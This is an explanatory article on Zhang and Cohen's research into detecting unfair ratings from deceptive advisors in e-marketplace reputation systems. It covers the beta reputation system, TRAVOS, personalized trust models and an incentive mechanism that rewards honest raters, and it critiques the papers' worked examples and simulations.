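# Jie Zhang and Robin Cohen on unfair ratings and deceptive advisors in reputation systems

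## The problem of unfair ratings and the methods that came before

A reputation system, such as eBay's feedback system, collects ratings of the traders in a market and shows them to anyone deciding whom to deal with. Such systems partly substitute for the law. Jøsang and Ismail (2002) note in *The Beta Reputation System* that in online trade it is often unclear which courts have jurisdiction, and that legal action often costs more than the goods are worth. But reputation systems depend on accurate ratings, and traders can have reasons to rate falsely. From 2006, Jie Zhang and Robin Cohen, computer scientists at the University of Waterloo in Canada, studied this problem of unfair ratings. They proposed a way for each buyer to work out whose ratings to believe, and later a market in which sellers reward buyers who rate honestly.

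Zhang and Cohen's setting is a simulated marketplace in which software agents, called buyers and sellers, trade on behalf of people. Sellers try to make the largest profit, buyers try to get good products cheaply, and either may deceive if that helps. Suppose a buyer wants a camera and finds a seller it has never dealt with. It asks the seller's previous buyers for ratings. A buyer who gives ratings is called an advisor, and any buyer can be one. In the simplest version, each rating is 1 (satisfied) or 0 (dissatisfied).

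### How advisors mislead

In 2000 Chrysanthos Dellarocas distinguished unfairly high ratings from unfairly low ones. Unfairly high ratings that promote a seller are usually called ballot stuffing. For example, a seller ships broken cameras, and five allied buyers each report a 1 (satisfied). Bad-mouthing means unfairly low ratings that harm a seller, as when buyers allied with a rival report 0 (dissatisfied) after good purchases, hoping to drive an honest seller out of the market. Flooding means submitting so many ratings that they distort a seller's overall record. If ten buyers each report one bad purchase and a single advisor submits forty ratings of 1, four fifths of the seller's ratings are favorable, although ten of the eleven advisors were dissatisfied.

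Jøsang and Ismail describe a real case of ballot stuffing, in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good feedback scores by praising one another and making some honest sales first. Zhang and Cohen (2006), in *Trusting Advice from Other Buyers in E-Marketplaces*, cite the case as a completed sale, but according to Jøsang and Ismail, the buyer grew suspicious and the deal fell through. At the time, eBay accepted ratings only after a successful transaction and attached a cost to each transaction, but Zhang and Cohen judged that these measures could not stop fraud.

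Buyers can give unfair ratings without being part of a plot. Where buyers and sellers rate each other, a buyer may give a high rating in the hope of getting one back, or a low one in revenge. Honest ratings can also mislead, because an advisor may have different tastes or may have dealt with the seller a year ago, before the service got worse. A method that treats every disagreement as a lie will therefore penalize honest advisors too.

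### The beta estimate

Most of the methods in this line of work start from the same small formula. It estimates how likely a seller is to behave well next time:

(positive ratings + 1) / (all ratings + 2)

A seller with seven positive ratings and one negative rating gets a score of (7 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.8, which is lower than the raw share of positive ratings, 0.875. The added numbers pull the score towards 0.5, but they matter less as the number of ratings grows. Seventy positive ratings and ten negative ones give 71/82, or about 0.87.

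The formula comes from the beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1. Here the curve shows how plausible each value of the seller's true probability of behaving well is, given the ratings so far, and the score is the curve's mean. Before any ratings arrive, the method treats every value as equally plausible, so the curve is flat and its mean is 0.5, which matches the formula's result of (0 + 1) / (0 + 2). A new seller therefore scores 0.5 because there is no evidence yet. A seller with fifty good and fifty bad ratings also scores 0.5, but the curve is tall and narrow because there is strong evidence that the seller behaves well about half the time.

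### The beta reputation system and its filter

The beta reputation system (BRS), which Jøsang and Ismail introduced, adds up everyone's positive and negative ratings of a seller separately and puts the two totals into the formula. A forgetting factor reduces the weight of old ratings as new ones come in, so that recent conduct counts for more. The factor ranges from 0, where only the latest rating counts, to 1, where old ratings keep their full weight.

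Simple pooling gives a liar's ratings full weight. Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska later added a defense, which Zhang and Cohen call iterated filtering. The system first pools all the ratings into one estimate for the seller. For each advisor, it then draws the beta curve for that advisor's ratings of the seller alone and finds the points that cut off the lowest 1% and the highest 1% of the area under the curve. If the pooled estimate falls outside these cut-offs, the system discards the advisor's ratings as unfair. It then pools the remaining ratings and repeats the test until it finds no more to discard. For an advisor with seven positive ratings and one negative, the cut-offs lie at about 0.45 and 0.98, so a pooled estimate of 0.3 would disqualify that advisor.

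The filter works only when a clear majority of ratings are fair. *Promoting Honesty in Electronic Marketplaces* (Zhang, 2009) illustrates this with four advisors who each rate a dishonest seller once. One honestly reports 0 and three falsely report 1. The pooled estimate is (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.67, which is well within the liars' cut-offs, so the filter keeps their ratings. The example only weakly supports the point, because a single rating gives such a wide curve that the filter would also fail to remove one liar among three honest advisors.

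The problem with majorities is clearer when each advisor gives ten ratings. If the three liars each report ten good sales and the honest advisor reports ten bad ones, the pooled estimate is 31/42, or 0.74. This is above the honest advisor's upper cut-off of about 0.34, so the filter removes the honest advisor and keeps all three liars. The dishonest seller's score then rises to 31/32, or 0.97. With three honest advisors and one liar, the filter correctly removes the liar.

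### TRAVOS

*TRAVOS*, developed by Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) at the University of Southampton, judges an advisor by how its past advice turned out for the particular buyer, rather than by how far it strays from the majority. The buyer first consults its own dealings with the seller and asks for advice only if those dealings are too few to give a confident estimate.

An advisor gives an opinion as two counts, such as seven good dealings and one bad, which the beta formula turns into 0.8. TRAVOS divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and treats all opinions in one bin as alike, since an advisor will seldom give exactly the same opinion twice. The buyer then looks up past cases where this advisor gave an opinion in the same bin and the buyer went on to deal with the seller being rated. The buyer counts how many of those dealings went well and how many badly, and draws a beta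 curve from the counts. The share of the area under the curve that falls inside the bin is the estimated probability that the advisor's opinion is accurate.

Take two bins, divided at 0.5, and suppose that eight earlier opinions in the upper bin led to two good dealings and six bad ones. Only about 9% of the area under the resulting curve lies above 0.5, so the advisor's accuracy is 0.09. (Zhang's thesis describes this step differently, taking the mean of the curve as the accuracy. That would give 0.3 here, a much milder discount.)

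TRAVOS next shrinks the opinion towards the flat curve that represents no information. The opinion's mean moves from 0.8 to 0.5 + 0.09 × (0.8 − 0.5), or about 0.53, and its spread widens in the same proportion. TRAVOS then converts the result back into counts. The original seven good dealings and one bad become about 0.23 good and 0.10 bad, so the eight together count as about a third of one dealing. The buyer adds these reduced counts to those from other advisors and applies the beta formula to the totals.

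Widening the spread protects against flooding. Under simple pooling, the advisor who reports the most dealings dominates the result. In an example from Teacy and colleagues, an opinion based on roughly 800 dealings has a mean of 0.66, which falls to 0.51 when the opinion is pooled with a neutral one based on roughly 10,000. The adjustment reduces very large counts the most, unless the advisor's accuracy is close to 1.

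TRAVOS offers little help to a new buyer. A buyer with no record of an advisor starts from a flat probability distribution, so the advisor's estimated accuracy is just the width of the bin (0.5 with two bins, 0.2 with five). TRAVOS then discounts a given opinion equally whether the unknown advisor is honest or not, which is cautious but does not help the buyer tell them apart. It also assumes that a seller's conduct stays the same over time, which Teacy and colleagues themselves called unsafe in many cases.

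### Zhang and Cohen's classification

Dellarocas had earlier proposed cluster filtering, which finds advisors with tastes similar to the buyer's, splits their ratings of a seller into a lower and a higher group, and treats the higher group as unfairly high. The method misses unfairly low ratings because they fall into the lower group, which it treats as fair.

Zhang and Cohen (2008), in *Evaluating the trustworthiness of advice about seller agents in e-marketplaces*, classified methods for handling unfair ratings by whose experience they use and which sellers they cover. A private method evaluates an advisor using only the buyer's own experience with the advisor's ratings, so two buyers may reach different verdicts on the same advisor. A public method compares the advisor's ratings with everyone else's and gives every buyer the same verdict. A local method uses only ratings of the seller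 under consideration, while a global method uses ratings of every seller the advisor has rated.

Zhang and Cohen placed three further methods in the scheme. GM-GC, by Chen and Singh, computes a reputation for each rater from all the ratings. Wang and Vassileva used a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, to judge advice in file-sharing networks. RRSMAN, by Buchegger and Le Boudec, handles false reports in mobile networks without fixed infrastructure.

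| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Global | GM-GC | TRAVOS, RRSMAN, Bayesian network |
| Local | Iterated filtering (BRS), cluster filtering | none |

A private and local method would have to judge an advisor by comparing the buyer's own ratings of one seller with the advisor's ratings of the same seller. The cell for such methods is empty because a buyer typically asks for advice about a seller it has little or no experience with, so it has few or no ratings to compare. A buyer that had made three purchases from the seller could make the comparison, but so few ratings would be weak evidence that an advisor is lying.

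The definitions are looser than the table suggests. Zhang and Cohen define a public method as one that uses all of an advisor's ratings of any seller. Read strictly, this would make every public method global and leave the BRS cell empty as well. Their argument depends mainly on the distinction between agreement with the majority and agreement with the buyer's own experience.

Zhang and Cohen wanted to fill a gap left by public and private methods. Public methods need most advisors to be honest. Private methods work even when most advisors lie, but they need a buyer with enough experience to check the advice, and that buyer needs it least. In *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings* (2008), Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen listed four conditions that a good method should withstand: a dishonest majority, flooding, buyers without experience, and sellers who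 change their behavior. They credited TRAVOS with handling the first two, BRS with the last two, and only their own method with all four.

Zhang and Cohen drew up that list themselves, and it differs from the one in their 2006 paper, where BRS with its filter and TRAVOS each met three of the four conditions. The complaint about majorities doesn't depend on either list. Teacy and colleagues had already made it against BRS, pointing out that when nobody has yet dealt with a seller, the only advisors who will offer an opinion are those with an incentive to lie. Zhang and Cohen responded by making both a private and a public estimate of each advisor's reliability, and by relying more on the buyer's own experience as it grows.

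### The authors and their papers

Zhang did this work as Cohen's doctoral student. The University of Waterloo page on Cohen, who has been a professor there since 1998, lists Zhang among her graduate students with a PhD in 2009, and Zhang's thesis thanks her as supervisor. Zhang then moved to Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, where he is now a professor and leads the Artificial Intelligence Group. Kate Larson, also at Waterloo, joined them for much of the work on incentives. The main papers are these:

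- 2006: *Trusting Advice from Other Buyers in E-Marketplaces* introduced the personalized approach, their method for judging advisors.
- 2007: *An Incentive Mechanism for Promoting Honesty in E-Marketplaces* outlined the scheme for rewarding honest buyers.
- 2008: *Evaluating the trustworthiness of advice about seller agents in e-marketplaces* extended the personalized approach from judging advisors to judging sellers.
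- 2008: *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, with Murat Şensoy, tested the approach against BRS and TRAVOS.
- 2008: *Theoretical Validation and Extended Experimental Support for a Trust-Based Incentive Mechanism*, with Larson, worked out the future profit that sellers can expect from the scheme.
- 2009: *Promoting Honesty in Electronic Marketplaces*, Zhang's thesis, joined the two lines of work.
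- 2010: *Leveraging a Social Network of Trust for Promoting Honesty in E-Marketplaces*, with Larson, offered proofs that honest rating pays.
- 2012: *Combining Trust Modeling and Mechanism Design for Promoting Honesty in E-Marketplaces*, with Larson, gave the full journal account of the incentive scheme.
- 2013: *A framework for trust modeling in multiagent electronic marketplaces* dealt with sellers who vary their behavior and with limits on sellers' bids.

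## How a buyer works out which advisors to trust

The personalized approach gives each buyer a trust value, between 0 and 1, for every advisor. This value is a weighted average of how often the advisor has agreed with that buyer (private reputation) and how often it has agreed with the majority of raters (public reputation). The buyer uses these values to discount advice about sellers. In their 2008 journal article, Zhang and Cohen describe the method for a market where a central server stores every rating and buyers can rate a seller only after a transaction.

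### Pairing ratings

Because a seller's conduct can change, the method divides time into short windows, such as a day, and compares the buyer's and advisor's ratings only when they are for the same seller in the same window. In each window, it pairs the buyer's latest rating with the advisor's last rating before it. If an advisor rates a seller forty times on Monday morning and the buyer rates that seller in the afternoon, the method counts only one pair, so the advisor gains nothing by submitting many ratings.

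Short windows produce few pairs, because a rating late on Monday cannot be paired with one early on Tuesday. Zhang and Cohen did not say which length is best, but suggested shorter windows for busier markets. In *Advisor Networks and Referrals for Improved Trust Modelling in Multi-Agent Systems*, a master's thesis that Cohen supervised, Gorner (2011) also pairs ratings from different windows, but gives a pair less weight the further apart the two ratings are.

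### Private and public reputation

A pair is positive if the two ratings are the same and negative if they differ. Private reputation applies the beta formula to these pairs:

private reputation = (N_pos + 1) / (N_all + 2)

Here N_all is the number of pairs the buyer has with this advisor across all the sellers both have rated, and N_pos is the number of those pairs that are positive.

For public reputation, the server compares each of the advisor's ratings with the majority of recent ratings of the same seller, counting only the latest rating from each buyer. It labels a rating fair if the rating agrees with the majority, even if the majority is wrong. The formula is the same, except that fair ratings replace positive pairs and all the advisor's ratings replace all pairs.

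### Weighing the two

The buyer relies on private reputation alone once it has enough pairs. The number it needs is

N_min = −(1 / (2ε²)) × ln((1 − γ) / 2)

where ε (epsilon) is the largest error the buyer will accept in the private reputation, γ (gamma) is how confident it wants to be that the error is no larger, and ln is the natural logarithm.

The formula comes from the Chernoff bound, a theorem about how far an observed share is likely to be from the true probability. After N independent pairs, the chance that the observed share of agreement is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Setting this bound equal to 1 − γ and solving for N gives the formula. With ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.8, the buyer needs about 29 pairs. Halving ε to 0.1 raises the number to about 115.

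The weight on private reputation, w, is N_all / N_min, with a maximum of 1. The trust value is then

trust value = w × private reputation + (1 − w) × public reputation

A buyer with no pairs therefore relies entirely on the majority, and relies on it steadily less as pairs accumulate. This steady shift is a design choice and does not follow from the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the advisor's rate of agreement stays constant.

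### An example with three advisors

In Zhang and Cohen's main example, three advisors have each rated the same five sellers once in each of five time windows, making 25 ratings per advisor. All five sellers are good, and most raters say so. One advisor is truthful and always reports 1, one always lies and reports 0, and one is erratic, reporting twelve 1s and thirteen 0s. The buyer has given these sellers 15 ratings, all of them 1, and each can be paired with a rating from each advisor.

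| Advisor | Positive pairs (of 15) | Private reputation | Fair ratings (of 25) | Public reputation | Trust value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 15 | 0.94 | 25 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Erratic | 8 | 0.53 | 12 | 0.48 | 0.506 |
| Liar | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

With ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.8, w is 15/29, or 0.52. The truthful advisor's trust value is then 0.52 × 0.94 + 0.48 × 0.96 = 0.95. A second buyer with only ten pairs gets values of 0.947, 0.514 and 0.054. These differ only slightly from the first buyer's because both buyers' experience agrees with the majority.

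### From trust values to a seller's score

The buyer now wants to judge a seller it has never dealt with. The truthful advisor gave this seller two 1s and then three 0s, while the erratic advisor gave it five 1s. The buyer ignores the liar because its trust value is not above the cut-off of 0.05.

Suppose an advisor with trust value T gave the seller p positive and n negative ratings in one window. The buyer counts the positive ratings as

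2Tp / ((1 − T)(p + n) + 2)

and the negative ones in the same way, with n in place of p on the top line. The rule comes from a theory of belief developed by Jøsang, in which distrust of a source turns part of its evidence into uncertainty. One rating from the truthful advisor counts as 0.927 of a rating, and one from the erratic advisor as 0.406. The buyer then multiplies each window's ratings by 0.9 for every window that has passed since, and puts the totals into the beta formula.

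The seller's score is 0.529, compared with 0.636 without the discount for trust. Zhang and Cohen assume that this seller behaves well almost half the time, so the discounted score is closer to the truth. If the buyer had dealt with the seller before, it would combine its own ratings with the advice, using the same kind of weight.

The discount is still too mild for the erratic advisor. An advisor who agrees with the buyer about half the time on ratings of 0 or 1 does little better than a coin toss, yet each of its ratings counts as 0.4 of a rating. *A Framework for Trust Modeling in Multiagent Electronic Marketplaces with Buying Advisors* (Zhang and Cohen, 2013) repeats the example with the truthful advisor as the buyer's only source. The same two 1s and three 0s then give a score of 0.39.

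### When most advisors lie

Zhang and Cohen argued in 2008 that the method still works when most ratings are unfair, because the buyer can rely more on private reputation. To show this, they kept all the ratings in the example but supposed that the majority now falsely reports 0. The server therefore labels the liar's ratings fair. Public reputation falls to 0.04 for the truthful advisor and rises to 0.52 for the erratic one and 0.96 for the liar. Private reputations stay the same. The trust values then depend heavily on ε:

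| ε | Pairs needed | Weight on private reputation | Truthful | Erratic | Liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 115 | 0.13 | 0.157 | 0.521 | 0.843 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 0.52 | 0.508 | 0.525 | 0.492 |
| 0.25 | 19 | 0.79 | 0.751 | 0.528 | 0.249 |

At ε = 0.1, the buyer trusts the liar most. At 0.2, the setting that worked well with an honest majority, the truthful advisor still ranks below the erratic one. The order is right only at 0.25. The truthful advisor ranks first once the weight on private reputation passes about 0.54, so two more pairs would have been enough at ε = 0.2. The example therefore supports the narrower claim that the method works despite a dishonest majority if the buyer already has a little over half the pairs it needs.

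A buyer has no obvious way to choose ε. It is meant to express how much error the buyer will tolerate, but a buyer who wants a more accurate private estimate has to rely on the majority for longer, which is safe only if the majority is honest. The buyer does not know whether it is, and the method ignores evidence about this in the buyer's own data. For example, if an advisor has agreed with the buyer 15 times out of 15 but has a public reputation of 0.04, the majority is probably wrong or has very different tastes from the buyer's.

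One answer is to set ε high. In their 2013 simulations, Zhang and Cohen used ε = 0.3 and a confidence of 0.8, because they considered direct experience the more reliable source. A buyer then needs only 13 pairs, and in the example it would ignore the majority and rank all three advisors correctly. If the majority were honest, ignoring it would make little difference, since the two reputations would nearly agree. But 13 pairs give only a rough estimate of an advisor's reliability. A high ε also doesn't help a new buyer with no pairs, who depends on the majority whatever ε is.

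### Combined reputation against public reputation alone

Zhang and Cohen tested the method in 2008 with 100 simulated sellers, 80 advisors and one buyer. The buyer and every advisor each rated 80 sellers picked at random. The researchers measured the buyer's trust in one advisor as they raised its share of unfair ratings from 10% to 100%. The other dishonest advisors lied at the same rate. Zhang and Cohen compared the full method with a version that used only public reputation.

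With 24 dishonest advisors (30%), trust in the advisor fell under both versions as it lied more. With 48 (60%), trust still fell under the full method, but under the public-only version it began to rise once more than 60% of the dishonest advisors' ratings were unfair. At that point only 36% of all ratings are unfair, so a simple count would suggest a later turning point. The server judges each rating against those already submitted, so small early majorities of unfair ratings may explain the difference.

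A further experiment tested whether judging advisors better helped a buyer judge sellers better. The sellers behaved dishonestly with probabilities from 0 to 0.9, and the buyer consulted its ten most trusted advisors. When 60% of advisors were dishonest, the public-only version gave higher scores to more dishonest sellers, while the full method ranked sellers correctly. Zhang and Cohen later also found that, in a simulated market with 90 buyers and 18 sellers, buyers who used both reputations earned more than those who used public reputation alone.

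These results show that private reputation can correct a misleading majority, but the conditions in the 2008 tests were favorable to it. A buyer and an advisor who each rate 80 of 100 sellers have about 64 sellers in common. If each common seller yields a pair, that is more than twice the 29 needed at ε = 0.2, and the buyer can ignore the majority. A buyer with that much experience also needs little advice. A separate test did vary experience, using buyers who had rated 10, 40 or 70 sellers, and all three trusted an advisor less the more it lied. But that test had only one advisor and no dishonest majority.

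Zhang and Cohen also reported that the method works in larger markets, because trust in an advisor stayed nearly constant as the number of sellers rose from 100 to 500. Half of that advisor's ratings were unfair, so its private reputation would be about 0.5, as would its public reputation if most raters are honest. The default score for an unknown advisor would also be about 0.5, so the test could hardly have shown a loss of accuracy.

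### Different tastes and two-valued ratings

An advisor whose ratings rarely agree with the buyer's may have different tastes rather than be lying. Zhang and Cohen anticipated this in 2006, when they wrote that a good method needs to allow for different preferences. Private reputation does so by lowering trust in any advisor whose ratings differ from the buyer's, whatever the reason. This works well for a buyer who only wants useful advice. Public reputation handles different tastes less well, because it lowers trust in an honest advisor with unusual tastes even for new buyers who share them.

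Their 2013 article narrows the problem by defining a rating of 1 more strictly. The seller must deliver the product, and it must be worth at least as much to the buyer as the seller promised in the bid. Zhang and Cohen consider only objective features, such as delivery time and warranty, and leave subjective ones to future work.

Honest buyers can still disagree under this definition, because each decides how much a feature matters. In the article's example, three-day delivery scores 5 and one-day delivery 10, while a two-year warranty scores 5 and a three-year warranty 10. Suppose a seller promises three-day delivery with a three-year warranty, but delivers in one day with a two-year warranty. A buyer who weights delivery at 0.4 and warranty at 0.6 was promised a value of 8 and received 7, so it reports 0. With the weights reversed, the buyer was promised 7 and received 8, so it reports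 1.

Ratings of only 0 or 1 also lose information, since a parcel that arrives a day late and one that never arrives can both earn a 0. Zhang and Cohen said in 2008 that they used two values for simplicity. They proposed a scale with more steps, using the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. This was still future work in 2013. It would require a new rule for comparing pairs of ratings, because two buyers who choose neighboring steps on a scale agree more closely than two who choose opposite ends.

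### How many advisors to consult

In the 2013 framework, the server keeps a neighbor list of trusted advisors for each buyer. A new buyer starts with random neighbors, and the server periodically replaces them with the most trusted candidates. It draws new candidates from buyers with high public reputations, so if most raters lie, honest advisors will have low public reputations and may never become candidates.

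A short list of advisors may include nobody who knows the seller, while a long one lets in unreliable advisors. Joshua Gorner and Cohen's first paper on how long the list should be appeared in the workshop proceedings *W29 TRUST 2010*. *Improving the Use of Advisor Networks for Multi-Agent Trust Modelling*, by Gorner, Zhang and Cohen (2011), compared two ways of limiting the list. A buyer can consult a fixed number of its most trusted advisors, or everyone whose trust value reaches a threshold.

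They used the 2008 simulation with 80 advisors and measured the error as the average gap between each seller's score and its true probability of behaving honestly. Scoring every seller 0.5 would give an error of 0.25. According to Gorner, thresholds below 0.5 gave an error of about 0.1 when 30% of advisors lied and about 0.2 when 60% did. A threshold of 0.55 cut these errors to 0.015 and 0.0075. At 0.9, almost no advisor qualified and the error rose to 0.25.

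A fixed number of advisors was harder to set because the best number depended on how many lied. Among the sizes Gorner tested, the best was 40 advisors when 30% lied, 30 when 60% lied and 10 when 90% lied. When 60% lie, only 32 of the 80 advisors are honest, so a list of 40 must include at least eight liars. If the buyer's trust values are accurate, a threshold excludes liars even when the buyer doesn't know how many there are.

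Gorner and colleagues recommended a threshold between 0.5 and 0.6, or a list of 25% to 40% of all advisors. With 500 advisors, similar thresholds worked well, and the best fixed number of advisors rose to about 200. Gorner found that in very large markets, a buyer could start from a random sample of 100 advisors and lose little accuracy, even when there were 1,000 in total.

Referrals can also improve short lists. If a trusted advisor has too little experience with the seller, the buyer searches that advisor's own list, from the most trusted down, for a replacement with enough experience. If nobody qualifies, the buyer searches the lists of the advisors it has just checked, up to a set number of steps. The buyer discounts the replacement's ratings by its own trust value for the replacement and ignores the referring advisor's opinion. Gorner proposed several ways to include that opinion but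 did not test them.

To test referrals, Gorner and colleagues reduced the number of sellers to 40 and let each advisor make 120 purchases, an average of three per seller. With 60% of advisors lying and only two advisors on the list, the error was 0.081. Referrals to advisors who had bought from the seller at least four times reduced it to 0.054. A list of five advisors without referrals had an even lower error, 0.034, and referrals added little to a list of 15. Referrals are therefore most useful when a buyer has to keep its list very short, for example to save memory or computing time. Gorner, Zhang and Cohen later published the work on list size and referrals in a journal article, *Improving trust modeling through the limit of advisor network size* (2013).

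## Rewarding buyers who rate sellers honestly

The personalized approach helps a buyer decide which ratings to believe, but it gives nobody a reason to rate honestly, or to rate at all. Rating takes effort, and a buyer who praises a good seller may have to compete with more buyers for that seller's goods. Zhang and Cohen proposed in *Design of a Mechanism for Promoting Honesty in E-Marketplaces* (2007) that sellers reward honest raters with lower prices or better products. Zhang and colleagues developed the scheme further in 2012.

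### How a purchase works

The market runs as a reverse auction, in which sellers compete to offer one buyer the best deal. In its request to the central server, the buyer states how much it values features such as delivery time and warranty. Interested sellers register, and the buyer scores each one using its own ratings and those of the advisors on its neighbor list. It admits only the sellers it trusts. These sellers look up the buyer's standing, which measures how widely other buyers trust its ratings, and then bid. The buyer pays the seller with the best offer and then rates that seller.

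In one example from the 2012 article, five sellers have trust scores of 0.39, 0.5, 0.83, 0.72 and 0.72, and the buyer's cut-off is 0.7, so only the last three may bid. Each offers a product worth 10 to the buyer. Their costs are 5, 6 and 8, and they ask for 6.06, 6.72 and 8.04. The buyer takes the cheapest offer and gains 3.94, while the seller earns 1.06.

The server uses the buyer's rating when it next updates the neighbor lists. If honest raters then appear on more lists, their standing rises and sellers offer them better terms, because a good rating from a widely trusted buyer brings a seller more future customers.

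### Measuring a buyer's standing

In the 2007 version, a buyer's standing is the number of neighbor lists it is on, divided by a constant and capped at 1. Zhang and Cohen set the constant to the number of buyers in their example, and treated buyers with a standing of at least 0.8 as reputable and those at 0.3 or below as disreputable. They had no formula yet for the size of the reward, so they chose the sellers' offers by hand. Reputable buyers gained 7 from a purchase, and disreputable ones lost 2.

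The 2012 version gives more weight to a place on the list of a buyer who itself has high standing. Every buyer starts with a standing of 1. In each round, a buyer's standing is divided among its neighbors in proportion to its trust in them, and each buyer's new standing is the sum of the shares it receives. The server repeats this until the numbers settle. In matrix form,

R = Lᵀ × R

where R lists the buyers' standings and L holds the trust values, scaled so that each buyer's shares add up to 1.

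Both papers use an example with six buyers, B1 to B6, each with a list of three neighbors. B1 is on nobody's list, and B2 is only on B1's. B3 is on the lists of B4, B5 and B6, all popular buyers. Counting lists alone would give B2 a third of B3's standing, but in the 2012 figures B2 has only about an eighth (1.31 against 10.95).

The formula alone doesn't produce the 2012 article's figures. Applied as printed, it gives B1 and B2 a standing of 0 and the other four buyers 1.5 each, but the article gives B1 0.8 even though B1 receives no shares. The formula also keeps the total standing at 6, whereas the article's final figures add up to 48. This difference in scale matters because the size of the reward depends on it. The article's first-round figures fit a variant that gives every buyer 0.1 and multiplies the shares by 0.9, much like the baseline in Google's PageRank.

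### How much a good rating is worth to a seller

A seller's surplus, S, is the product's value to the buyer minus its cost to the seller. If m sellers bid, and their surpluses are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a seller's best price is its cost plus S/m. The buyer gets the rest of the surplus.

A seller that also looks ahead adds its expected future gain from satisfying this buyer:

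E = (S / m²) × ΔP × R

Here ΔP is the increase in the chance that the buyer will admit the seller to a later auction, and R is the buyer's standing. Their product estimates the total increase across all buyers, since the buyer's rating influences others. Each extra auction is worth S/m² to the seller, who has a 1/m chance of winning it and earning a profit of S/m.

The seller then passes part of this gain to the buyer as a reward:

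D = (1/m) × [(λE)^m / (S + λE)^(m−1) + (m − 1)λE]

The factor λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, lets the seller discount gains that may not arrive. The first term in the brackets is usually tiny, so with three bidders the reward is about two thirds of λE. The seller can take the reward off the price or improve the product by an equal value.

In the six-buyer example, S is 2 for every sale, three sellers bid, ΔP is 0.2 and λ is 1. For B1, E is (2/9) × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.036. Rounding this to 0.04 gives the article's reward of 0.027, while the unrounded value would give 0.024. B1's product is worth 3 and costs the seller 1, so the price is 1 + 0.667 − 0.027 = 1.640 and B1's profit is 1.360. For B5, E is 0.52 and the reward is 0.354. B5's product is worth 10, costs the seller 8 and sells for 8.313, so B5's profit is 1.687.

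| Buyer | Neighbor lists it is on | Standing (2007) | Standing (2012) | Reward (2012) | Profit (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.027 | 1.360 |
| B2 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.31 | 0.040 | 1.373 |
| B3 | 3 | 0.50 | 10.95 | 0.333 | 1.666 |
| B4 | 4 | 0.67 | 11.46 | 0.347 | 1.681 |
| B5, B6 | 5 | 0.83 | 11.74 | 0.354 | 1.687 |

B5 gets a better product than B1, but the surplus is the same, so the entire 0.327 difference in profit comes from the rewards. The size of these rewards is doubtful, however. For B5, ΔP × R is 2.35, an average increase of 0.39 for each of the six buyers. This is almost twice the increase of 0.2 for B5, who made the purchase. With a standing of 1.5, B5's reward would be only about 0.04.

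### The four propositions

Zhang and colleagues offered proofs of four propositions. Their premises and conclusions are as follows:

1. A seller's expected future gain rises with the buyer's standing, and the best reward rises with that gain. Therefore, equally productive sellers do best by giving larger rewards to buyers with higher standing.
2. A seller's best price falls as its surplus rises, and expected future gain works like extra surplus. Therefore, sellers with different costs also charge less to buyers with higher standing.
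3. A buyer's profit is the value of its purchases minus their price, and prices fall as its standing rises. Honest rating raises its standing. Therefore, buyers gain by rating honestly.
4. Buyers admit only a limited number of trusted sellers, and a seller who cheats a buyer loses all later business with that buyer. Rewards lower the price a cheat can collect, while later sales repay honest sellers for the rewards they give. Therefore, sellers gain by being honest.

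The mathematics for the third proposition shows only that profit rises with standing. The article asserts that honest rating raises standing, but doesn't prove it. The six-buyer example doesn't prove it either, because it assigns the neighbor lists instead of deriving them from anyone's ratings. Whether honest raters get onto more lists depends on the trust model, which can favor liars when most ratings are unfair and buyers have little experience of their own.

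Standing also depends on how often a buyer rates. In the 2007 simulation, buyers who made more purchases, and so gave more ratings, had higher standing. In a 2012 test where every buyer was honest, those who rated all their purchases had higher standing and more profit than those who rated a third. This encourages buyers to submit ratings, but two equally honest buyers can receive different rewards.

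The third proposition also leaves out what a buyer could earn by lying, such as a bribe from a seller for false praise. In the six-buyer example, moving from the lowest standing to the highest is worth 0.327 per purchase, and a buyer would probably lose only a small part of that by giving a single false rating. A modest bribe could therefore be worth more than the lost reward.

The fourth proposition builds on economic research on procurement by Kim (1998) and by Calzolari and Spagnolo (2006), which found that choosing a limited number of trustworthy bidders can make honesty profitable. But the proposition's premise about lost business is stronger than the trust model supports. Under the beta formula, a seller with nine good ratings and one bad one scores 0.83, so a buyer with a cut-off of 0.7 would still admit that seller to its next auction.

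### Other assumptions

A seller needs to know ΔP to set the reward. If its estimate is too high, it gives away more than it will recover in later sales. Zhang and colleagues suggested that sellers could learn the best value from experience, but left this to future work. ΔP also probably differs between sellers. If most buyers already admit a seller, it has little to gain from another good rating, so under the formula it would offer almost no reward.

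The scheme also needs a trustworthy central server. The server uses the ratings to calculate how much buyers trust one another, so buyers cannot misreport whom they trust. But a dishonest operator could sell high standing to anyone.

Ratings must be objective, recording only whether the seller kept its promise. Buyers and sellers must also be rational, meaning that they seek the most profit. But a rational buyer that is about to leave the market has no future rewards to lose. Zhang and colleagues replied that the trust model can still detect such a buyer's lies, which protects other buyers but doesn't give the departing one a reason to be honest.

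### The simulations

The main 2012 simulation had 90 buyers and 9 sellers trading for 30 days, and the researchers averaged the results over 500 runs. A third of the buyers never lied in their ratings, a third lied 20% of the time and a third 40%. A third of the sellers never cheated, a third cheated in 25% of their sales and a third in 75%. Each buyer started with five random neighbors and made at most one purchase a day. Every day, six buyers left and six similar ones replaced them.

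After about ten days, buyers who lied less had clearly higher standing and earned more. This supports the missing step, that honesty leads to higher standing, at least in a market where only about a fifth of ratings are unfair. The profit gap between honest and lying buyers was small, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to buyers making at most 30 purchases. The 2007 simulation, with 100 buyers over 20 days, also found a small gap. Nobody paid buyers to lie in either simulation, so the results don't show whether the reward is large enough to outweigh a bribe.

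Honest sellers earned more than dishonest ones. In a separate comparison, sellers who adjusted their offers to each buyer's standing earned more than sellers who charged everyone the same price.

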